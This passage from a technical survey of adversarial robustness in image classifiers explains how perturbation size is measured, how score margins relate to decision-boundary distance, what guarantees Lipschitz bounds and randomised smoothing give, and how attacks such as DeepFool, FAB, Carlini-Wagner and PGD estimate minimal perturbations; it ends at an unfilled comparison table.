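For text, the equivalent of the pixel count is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Deleting "never" from "the film was never dull" has a size of one when counted in words, but it reverses the meaning. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, note that newer attacks are therefore designed to limit the change in meaning. Some allow only synonyms as replacements. Many also use a language model to convert both texts into lists of numbers and limit the angle between the lists.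 Raina and Gales define a text's minimum perturbation size as the smallest such distance at which an allowed edit changes the prediction. The size therefore depends on the attack's rules about edits, whereas the L2 norm of an image perturbation is the same whichever attack found it.

### Whether the norms match what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary, because slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image hardly changes how it looks but alters nearly every pixel value. In their two examples, the L2 distance between the original and altered images was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43.

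To show that it is not sufficient, they asked 399 people to label images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table shows how often each group gave the correct label.

| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
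| Under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about the budgets in use now, because the limits tested were much larger. An L2 norm of 6 is 12 times the usual budget, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be fooled at lower limits. The MNIST result is harder to dismiss, because the hand-edited digits that misled people had slightly fewer altered pixels on average than those an existing attack produced.

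Later studies tested whether people notice the perturbation. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed photographs of faces. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and picked out the perturbed photograph 61% of the time at 8/255. Perturbations with the same budget can also differ in visibility. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 grey levels, and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others.

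One alternative is LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how noticeable various kinds of perturbation were to people. It can distinguish perturbations that have the same or nearly the same norm. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), limiting an L1 attack on ImageNet to changes of at most 4/255 per value reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 89% to 86%. But LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is also vulnerable to attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that L-infinity perturbations of at most 0.05 can produce a large LPIPS distance between images with the same content.

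Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that norm-based limits match real attacks poorly. They defend these limits because a precise definition lets different researchers test the same claim, and because a network that fails under small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. On this view, a norm measures distance and need not model human vision, as long as the limit is small enough that the correct label stays the same.

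That defence works well for comparing how sensitive a network is to changes in different inputs, but less well if the size of a perturbation is meant to represent the attacker's risk of being noticed. The same faint noise may be obvious on a clear sky and invisible on gravel, so an image of the sky could be closer to the boundary than one of gravel and still be harder to attack unnoticed. Sharif and colleagues raise the possibility of setting a separate limit for each image, but point out that a person would have to judge every image unless the limits could be chosen automatically.

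## Why a small score margin usually means a small perturbation

An input's distance to the decision boundary depends on its score margin and on how quickly that margin shrinks as the input changes. In a linear classifier, the margin shrinks at the same rate from every starting point, so the inputs with small margins are the ones near the boundary. In a neural network, the rate varies, so a smaller margin reliably means a shorter distance only where the rates differ less than the margins do.

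### The distance in a linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes, and let s(x) be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2. In a linear classifier,

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The classifier returns class 1 if s(x) is positive, and s(x) is then also the score margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input, so it reaches the boundary if

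w·δ = −s(x).

The boundary distance is the size of the smallest δ that meets this condition. To find it, we calculate how much a perturbation of size r can lower the score.

Under the L2 norm, w·δ is the product of ‖w‖₂, ‖δ‖₂ and the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The score falls fastest when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w, and it then falls by r‖w‖₂. The distance is therefore

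d₂(x) = s(x) / ‖w‖₂.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same result geometrically. The shortest path from the input to the boundary is the perpendicular, which gives the perturbation δ = −s(x)w / ‖w‖₂².

Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker may move every value by r. The best plan is to lower each value that has a positive weight and raise each value that has a negative one, all by the full r. The score then falls by r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is r times the L1 norm of the weights, so

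d∞(x) = s(x) / ‖w‖₁.

In each case the denominator is the norm of the weights that is dual to the norm measuring the perturbation. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. For a perturbation measured in L1, the denominator is therefore the largest absolute weight.

The pixel count has no dual norm, and using it requires a limit on how far each value can change. If the limit is c, altering value i lowers the score by at most c|wᵢ|. The attacker alters the values with the largest |wᵢ| first, until the reductions add up to s(x). This alters the fewest values possible, because no other set of k values can lower the score by more.

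The L-infinity formula also shows which inputs an attacker can flip with a fixed budget ε. The attacker can reduce any input's margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, so the inputs that flip are those with a smaller margin. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%, so almost every digit had a margin below 0.25‖w‖₁.

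### A worked example

Let the weights be 3, −1, 2 and 0.5, with no bias. Their L1 norm is 6.5 and their L2 norm is √14.25, or about 3.77. The table compares two inputs that both get the label 1.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Score | 0.65 | 5.5 |
| Confidence | 66% | 99.6% |
| L-infinity distance | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| L2 distance | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| Values to alter, each by at most 1 | 1 | 3 |

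For input A, the L-infinity attack changes the values to 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.0, which gives a score of exactly zero. Lowering the first value by 0.22 would be enough on its own. For input B, moving the first and third values by 1 removes only 5 of the 5.5 points, so the attacker must change the second value as well. The L2 attack on B lowers the first value by 1.16, which is impossible if values must stay between 0 and 1. With that restriction, the L2 distance rises slightly to 1.48.

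B's score is 8.5 times A's, and its unrestricted L2 and L-infinity distances are also 8.5 times A's. Their confidences, 66% for A and 99.6% for B, rank the two inputs correctly but don't reflect that ratio.

Multiplying all four weights by ten raises input A's score to 6.5 and its confidence to 99.8%, higher than B's was before. But the norms of the weights also become ten times as large, so all the distances stay the same, and A is still 0.10 from the boundary in the L-infinity norm. B's score rises to 55, so B still scores higher than A.

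### Many values and random noise

The L-infinity distance is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all n weights, which is why L-infinity attacks on images can be so faint. If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √n times ‖w‖₂, so the L-infinity distance is the L2 distance divided by √n. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, makes the argument for weights that point in a random direction, where the factor is about 0.8√n. The factor seems to be smaller in trained networks. Carlini and Wagner's average distances for CIFAR-10, 0.17 in L2 and 0.0092 in L-infinity, differ by a factor of 18.

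Larger images are not always easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a fixed change to each value changes the score in proportion to the number of values. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score itself can grow just as fast, which would leave the attacker no better off. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Although the large images had about 50 times as many pixels, the typical change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.155 compared with 0.16 for the small images.

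Tanay and Griffin also describe a task with 10,000 pixels in which no faint attack exists. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, an L-infinity change of 0.5, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

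Untrained networks behave differently from the enlarged digits. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard designs, the L1 norm of their gradient grows as √n. The usual starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the logits at a steady size, but the absolute values of n such weights still add up to about √n. The margin therefore stays the same while the denominator grows. In both cases, n is the same for every image that a given network classifies, so it affects how small the distances are overall and which budgets can separate easy images from hard ones.

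The change per value that random noise needs does not shrink as n grows. To cross a flat boundary, the noise must be about √n times as long as the L2 distance, because only about 1/√n of its length lies along the shortest route. Spread over n values, that makes the typical change per value about as large as the entire length of the chosen perturbation. For an ImageNet photograph with an L2 distance of 0.32, the noise would have to change a typical value by about 0.32, or 82 grey levels.

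Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √n relation for linear classifiers and extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature. They estimated the factor at about 400 for ImageNet. The distance to the boundary varies from one random direction to another, so the constants in the theorem span a wide range.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who draws m random directions and can combine them freely. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times the L2 distance, which is a factor of 10 when m is 1% of n. They tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. With m at 1% of n, the perturbations were on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted. An attacker who can combine even a small number of random directions, relative to n, therefore needs a much smaller perturbation than random noise does.

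### From two classes to a neural network

With more than two classes, the predicted class i has a separate lead over every other class j. In a linear classifier that lead is zᵢ − zⱼ, and its weights are wᵢ − wⱼ. The attacker has to remove only one of the leads, so the distance is

d(x) = min over j ≠ i of (zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

with the dual norm in the denominator. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picture the inputs with label i as a many-sided solid, and the formula finds its nearest face.

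The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose class i leads the second class by 1 and the third by 1.5, and the norms of the weight differences are 2 and 6. Dividing each lead by its norm gives a distance of 0.5 to the boundary with the second class and 0.25 to the boundary with the third. The score margin is 1, the lead over the second class, even though the boundary with the third class is closer. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that this cannot happen if all the weight vectors are equally far apart, because every lead is then divided by the same norm.

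A neural network has no single set of weights for a lead, but near a given input its gradient plays the same part. The gradient ∇m lists how fast the score margin m changes with each input value. For a small perturbation,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ,

which has the form of the linear classifier. If the runner-up's boundary is the nearest one, then

d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖,

again with the dual norm. Otherwise the attacker makes the same calculation for each class and takes the smallest result.

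Many networks use ReLU, a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into a very large number of regions and is exactly linear within each one. The formula is exact if every point within the distance it gives lies in the same region as the input. Otherwise it is an estimate. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, improves the estimate by repeating the calculation at each new point it reaches. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's local robustness as the L2 distance given by this linear approximation.

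The formula contains the margin's slope as well as the margin, so ranking images by margin alone works only if the margins are on the same scale and the slopes are similar in size across images and change little on the way to the boundary.

### Different slopes at different inputs

The closer two images' margins are, the more similar their slopes must be for the margins to show which image is nearer the boundary. If a network gave two images margins of 0.65 and 5.5, the same as inputs A and B, the second would be farther from the boundary unless its slope was more than about 8.5 times as steep. With margins of 2 and 2.2, the order would reverse if the second image's slope was just over 10% steeper. The margin is therefore better at separating clearly borderline images from clearly safe ones than at ordering images with similar margins.

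Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, give some idea of how much slopes vary. They altered CIFAR-10 training images in ways that keep their labels, such as flipping and cropping, and divided the change in the logits by the change in the image. After 12 rounds of training, the median was 0.22. Nine images in ten were below 0.42, about twice the median, and 99 in 100 were below 0.66, but the highest value was 2.79. The measure is only a rough guide, because a flipped image is a long way from the original and an attacker would choose a steeper direction.

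Slopes can also differ systematically. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's plots of ships and aeroplanes, confidence fell faster from misclassified images than from correctly classified ones. The margin therefore makes these misclassified images look more robust to perturbation than they are.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* supports dividing the score margin by the slope, since it reports a one-to-one relation between a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability. But an average cannot show whether the same network has similar slopes at two different images.

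Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the score margin would rank images correctly by their distance from the boundary under two conditions. The layers before the last turn an image into a list of features, and they would have to stretch distances by the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. The last layer is linear, and its weight vectors would have to be equally far apart. The researchers found that, in adversarially trained networks, an image's distance from the boundary was correlated with the distance between its features and those of its closest adversarial example, and that this feature distance was correlated with the score margin. Both results fit the hypothesis of a constant stretching factor, but they don't rule out some variation from image to image.

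### Slopes that change on the way

The formula assumes that the slope at the input continues all the way to the boundary. This can fail if an attacker applies the formula to the confidence instead of the score, dividing the excess over 50% by the slope of the confidence. For input A, the estimated L2 distance is 0.18, close to the true 0.17. For input B, the estimate is 32, but the true distance is 1.46. The estimate for B is too large because softmax flattens out near 100%, which makes the slope there tiny even though the classifier is linear and its boundary is flat. The same flattening stalled the first attack by Biggio and colleagues on neural networks that detected malware.

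Using logits removes this source of error, but a network's logits can level off too. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) describes the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. For an image in one of these flat regions, the slope is close to zero, so the formula would place the boundary much too far away.

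Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are much closer to linear, because designers choose components that are easy to train. Their evidence is that their attack succeeds with one step based on the gradient at the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by computing exactly where the linear regions of a network begin and end. Images and their adversarial examples lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that these results refute the assumption behind the linear explanation.

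That means the route from the image to the boundary crosses more than one linear region. It doesn't show how wrong the distance formula is, because a route can cross many regions whose slopes are almost the same. Measuring the error would require comparing the formula's estimate with the measured distance for each image.

Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through randomly chosen images for three networks and found that the boundary was nearly flat except where the borders with two different classes met. This explains why their predictions for noise were so accurate. But a flat boundary does not guarantee a steady slope, as input B shows.

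### Scores on different scales

Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten, as in the worked example, does not change how images rank by margin within that network, but it means the margins can no longer be compared with another network's. A margin cut-off that identifies borderline images in one network may therefore be useless in another.

Within one linear region, let the lead over another class be w·x + β. Walker and colleagues show that changing the direction of w can increase the L2 distance, (w·x + β)/‖w‖₂, when scaling cannot. The first term, w·x/‖w‖₂, depends on the direction of w but not its length, and it is largest, at ‖x‖₂, when w points along the image x. If β/‖w‖₂ is at most λ, the distance is at most ‖x‖₂ + λ. Training can raise the margin by making w longer, but it can increase the first term of the distance only by changing the direction of w.

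Asante and colleagues use scale to prove that a large margin is no guarantee of stability. Choose any margin τ, however large, any loss ε, however small, and any rate of change C, however large. There is then a classifier and an input for which

- the score margin is greater than τ,
- the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, is less than ε, and
- the logits change at a rate greater than C near the input.

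The proof is by construction. Let the logit of class 1 be M − kt, where t is the distance moved in a fixed direction, and let the logit of class 2 be zero. At the input, t = 0, so the margin is M and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᴹ), which approaches zero as M grows. The logit of class 1 changes by k per unit of distance, and k can be any number. With M = 10 and k = 1,000, the classifier has 99.995% confidence at an input 0.01 from the boundary.

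The theorem shows that a distance cannot be calculated from a margin without knowing the slope, but it has limited bearing on rankings. The boundary lies at M/k, so it can be far away even when the score changes quickly, if the margin is large enough. With M = 1,000 and k = 100, it is 10 units away. The constructed classifier is also linear, so its margins rank all inputs perfectly by distance.

Their experiments suggest that slopes carry information that margins lack. To save computation, they applied adversarial training to only 20% of the images in each CIFAR-10 batch. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 38.5% when they chose the least stable images, 31.9% when they chose by margin, and 32.0% when they chose at random. This is only indirect evidence about distances, because the images most useful in training need not be the ones nearest the boundary.

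### Lower bounds from a maximum slope

A limit on the slope turns the estimate into a guarantee. Suppose that the lead of class i over class j never changes by more than Lⱼ times the size of the perturbation. Lⱼ is then a Lipschitz constant of that lead, and no perturbation smaller than the lead divided by Lⱼ can remove it. It follows that

d(x) ≥ min over j ≠ i of (zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / Lⱼ.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the bound in this form. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid Lⱼ is the dual norm of wᵢ − wⱼ, and the bound equals the distance to the decision boundary. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the case where a single constant K limits the change in the logit vector. One logit can fall while another rises, so under the L2 norm the guaranteed distance is the score margin divided by √2·K.

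The constant can be global, valid for all possible inputs, or local, valid only within some radius of x. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* uses local constants. A global constant has to be large enough for the steepest change in scores anywhere in the input space, so it gives a poor bound for an image in a region where the scores change slowly. But a local bound applies only within the radius where its constant is valid.

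Good constants are hard to find for a large network. Programs commonly compute one constant per layer and multiply them. If three layers can each double a distance, the product is 8, even if no single perturbation is doubled by all three. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) notes that the resulting guarantees can be very loose. As a remedy, it proposes keeping the constants small during training and also training the network to increase the certified distance.

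A Lipschitz bound guarantees that an input with a large margin is far from the boundary, but an input with a small margin can also be far away. In an earlier example, one input had a margin of 6 that shrank by 60 per unit of distance, and another had a margin of 2 that shrank by 4. A Lipschitz constant of 60 is valid for both and gives lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.033 on their distances to the boundary. The true distances are 0.1 and 0.5, so both bounds are correct but rank the inputs in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues point out more generally that a network can satisfy a Lipschitz condition without being margin-consistent.

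A guarantee about order needs a minimum slope as well. Suppose that the margin never shrinks faster than L per unit of distance, and that an attacker can always find a direction in which it shrinks by at least ℓ. Then

m(x)/L ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x)/ℓ.

If one input's margin is more than L/ℓ times another's, the first input must also be farther from the boundary. In a linear classifier with two classes, L and ℓ are equal, so the margins always give the right order. If the steepest slope in a network were eight times the gentlest, the margins of inputs A and B would still give the right order, because they differ by a factor of 8.5. In the example with margins of 6 and 2, L/ℓ is 15 and the margins differ only by a factor of 3, so the right order isn't guaranteed, and the input with the larger margin is in fact closer to the boundary.

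### A guaranteed link through noise

Randomised smoothing builds a classifier with a known limit on its slope. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any classifier, make many copies of an image, and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

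With two classes, let p be the winning label's share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. If σ is 0.5, a share of 60% guarantees a radius of 0.13 and a share of 99% guarantees 1.16. With more classes, and a share q for the runner-up, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2.

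The proof uses the worst-case classifier, which makes a given perturbation δ most effective while still giving the original image a vote of p. This classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ affects its vote, and that noise has standard deviation σ however many values the image has. For a share p of the noisy copies to fall on the original image's side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A perturbation of length r towards the boundary reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

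For a linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. With σ = 0.5, about 63% of the noisy copies of input A and 99.8% of the noisy copies of input B would get the label 1. The formula converts these shares back into the L2 distances of 0.17 and 1.46.

Unlike softmax confidence, the vote share doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises A's confidence, but each noisy copy keeps its label, so the share stays at 63%. In effect, smoothing replaces the network's own score with Φ⁻¹(p), and Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that this score never changes by more than 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. The guarantee is therefore a Lipschitz bound with a constant known in advance.

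The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is often less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, but 12% of images had a guarantee up to a radius of 3. The vote share has to be estimated, which took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the guaranteed radius is only about 4σ. All images that reach this limit get the same radius, although their true distances from the decision boundary may differ.

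A low vote share does not prove that the boundary is near, either. A classifier could divide the space of images into specks much finer than the noise, with 60% of the specks labelled 1 and the rest labelled 2. Label 1 then gets about 60% of the vote for every image. With σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.13, but the smoothed classifier has no boundary because it returns 1 everywhere.

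## How the boundary distance of one input is measured

Finding the boundary distance takes one division for a linear classifier. For a deep network, Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Exact methods exist for some ReLU networks, but they are far too slow for the large networks commonly used. Researchers therefore try to bound the distance from above and below.

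### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives an upper bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary. If a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.30 changes an image's label, the distance is at most 0.30, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the altered image. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Such proofs can come from Lipschitz constants, randomised smoothing, or verifiers, which are programs that analyse a network's layers to show that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. Both bounds must refer to the same classifier. A smoothing guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so it cannot be paired with an attack on the original network.

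Carlini and Wagner point out that lower bounds are much harder to prove in practice, while an attack that often fails gives an upper bound too loose to be useful. Experiments on large networks usually report only upper bounds, which limits what they can show about which of two inputs is closer to the boundary. Suppose an attack flips image A at 0.12 and image B at 0.30. A's distance is at most 0.12, but B's could be 0.05 if the attack missed a smaller perturbation. Only a lower bound above 0.12 for B would prove that A is closer.

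Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest successful perturbation. Fixed-budget attacks search for any successful perturbation within a limit ε, so measuring a distance with them requires trying several limits. The computation for either kind is usually counted in forward passes through the network, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

### Following the slope to the boundary

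DeepFool treats the network as linear, jumps to where the boundary would be if that were true, and repeats. In each round, it

1. computes the logits and their gradients at the current point,
2. uses the formula for linear classifiers to estimate the distance to the boundary with each other class,
3. moves the image straight to the boundary with the smallest estimate, and
4. stops if the label has changed.

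DeepFool's perturbation is the sum of its moves, lengthened by 2% to carry the image across the boundary. The method also has a version for the L-infinity norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. Three rounds on a ten-class network take about 60 passes, according to a formula in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022).

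DeepFool is fast partly because it stops after the first move that changes the label, which may end well past the boundary. Suppose an image can move in only one direction, and its lead after a move of length t is 3 − 2t − t². The boundary is at t = 1. At the start, the lead is 3 and falls at a rate of 2, so DeepFool moves the image by 1.5. The lead is then −2.25, so the label has changed and DeepFool returns a distance of about 1.5. In more dimensions, the moves can also drift sideways, because each one is calculated from the latest point without accounting for that point's distance from the original. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.85, five times the 0.17 for their own attack.

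Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack to fix these faults. It has versions for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Like DeepFool, it estimates the nearest boundary by treating the network as linear around the current point. It then finds two points on that estimated boundary, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two, usually with a small step beyond it. Including the point nearest to the original image keeps the search from drifting away from that image. FAB also includes the limits on pixel values in this calculation, whereas DeepFool clips the result to those limits afterwards.

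When the label changes, FAB records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original. In the one-dimensional example, it would move from 1.5 to 1.35, where the lead is −1.52 and falls at a rate of 4.7. Its next estimate of the boundary, without the extra step, would be 1.03. After the last round, FAB uses three more forward passes to search the straight line between the original and the best altered image.

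Each round takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 rounds take about 300 passes. Croce and Hein repeated the whole search up to 100 times from random points near the original image. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the pull towards the original, the step back and the restarts each improved on DeepFool's results.

### Putting a price on size

The Carlini–Wagner attack combines the size of the perturbation and its success in one quantity. For a chosen wrong class, it minimises

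‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is the amount by which the chosen class's logit trails the highest other logit. Once the chosen class leads, f is zero. The constant c sets the price of failure. If c is too small, leaving the image alone is the cheapest option and the attack fails. If c is too large, the first steps rush towards the chosen class by a needlessly long route. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In a test on MNIST, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

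To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack expresses the altered value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in that range, and adjusts w instead of the pixel value. It can also start from several random points near the image, because a single descent may find a perturbation that is smaller than those around it but not the smallest overall.

This thorough search takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 400,000 forward and backward passes for one image and one wrong class. Finding the nearest boundary with any class requires repeating the search for every wrong class. Far fewer steps are often enough, since the search reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

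The L-infinity norm needs a different penalty because it depends only on the largest change. Reducing that change lets another become the largest, and the search can swing back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner penalise the part of every change that exceeds a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most common fixed-budget attack. In the L-infinity version, each step shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that makes the correct class less likely. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the attack brings it back to that limit. The result is a success or a failure at that ε.

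A binary search turns these results into a distance. If PGD succeeds at 0.08, the experimenter tries 0.04, and if it fails there, 0.06. Ten halvings narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. With 100 steps at each of ten budgets, the total is 2,000 passes. Croce and Hein regard having to restart at every ε as a clear disadvantage of PGD, but the search can find small distances. Carlini and Wagner searched over ε with a similar multi-step attack and got an average L-infinity distance of 0.0078 on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the 0.0092 from their own attack. A single-step attack gave 0.015.

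The binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. But the attack may fail at a larger budget, even though that budget allows all the same perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the single-step attack failed on some images however large they made ε. One such failure can send the search towards budgets that are too large. Trying a fixed list of budgets and keeping the smallest successful perturbation avoids this problem.

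Scionis and colleagues adapted a form of PGD so that the budget changes during a run. The attack starts from the linear estimate of the distance, then shrinks the budget when it succeeds and expands it when it fails.

### Searching with labels alone

Some attacks need no gradients or scores. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes one with versions for the L2 and L-infinity norms. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, explains that this attack begins by adding random noise to the image until the label changes. A binary search between the original and the noisy image then finds a point on the boundary, usually far from the original.

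At that point, small random changes produce the original label on one side of the boundary and a different label on the other. The attack averages the directions of these changes according to their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It uses this estimate to choose a better point, returns to the boundary with another binary search, and repeats, aiming to end each round closer to the original image. Each label requires one forward pass. A close estimate of the distance can take many more labels than a first success, because each round needs a new estimate of the direction from many random changes.

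Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, combined a similar approach with gradients. Their attack starts from the closest image in the dataset that the network labels differently. It finds the boundary between the two images, then moves along it towards the original. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate the local direction of the boundary and solves a small optimisation problem to get as close to the original as possible without leaving the boundary. The attack has versions for all the norms used here, including the pixel count.

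### Searching for the fewest pixels

The pixel count is hard to minimise by following gradients, because it jumps from zero to one however slightly a pixel changes. The saliency-map attack, or JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), builds up a set of altered pixels two at a time. For every pair, it uses gradients to calculate

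- α, the effect of raising both pixels on the chosen wrong class's logit, and
- β, the combined effect on all the other logits.

Among the pixel pairs with positive α and negative β, the attack picks the one with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to an extreme value. It repeats this until the network returns the chosen class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. In the original tests, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input values on average.

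JSMA needs only a few passes per step, but it has to compare every pair of pixels. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, Carlini and Wagner put this at about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per step, which made the attack unusable on ImageNet. The selection rule can also reject useful changes. For example, JSMA won't alter a pixel if doing so raises the chosen class's score by 10 and another class's score by 15, even if that other class has no chance of winning.

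Carlini and Wagner's own pixel-count attack instead starts by running the L2 attack with every pixel allowed to change. It then finds the pixel whose change contributed least, restores its original value and keeps it fixed. It repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. For the easiest wrong class on MNIST, this method altered 8.5 pixels on average, compared with 17 to 20 for two versions of JSMA.

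A newer attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ),

with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as zero. Because the total varies smoothly, it has a gradient that an attack can follow. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Move the image in the direction that reduces the correct class's lead and the approximate count.
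2. Bring any invalid pixel values back into range.
3. Erase every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold if the network now misclassifies the image, and lower it otherwise.

σ-zero keeps the successful perturbation that changes the fewest values. With 1,000 iterations, it makes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its median perturbation changed 11 of the 3,072 values, counting each colour channel separately. The best version of Brendel and colleagues' attack changed 16, and several others changed between 24 and 90. On a standard ImageNet network, the median was 5 for σ-zero and 7 for the Brendel attack, but σ-zero took about 1.2 seconds per image and the Brendel attack took 232.

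The table compares the main algorithms. The costs are for one image and depend on the settings.

| Algorithm | What it minimises | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
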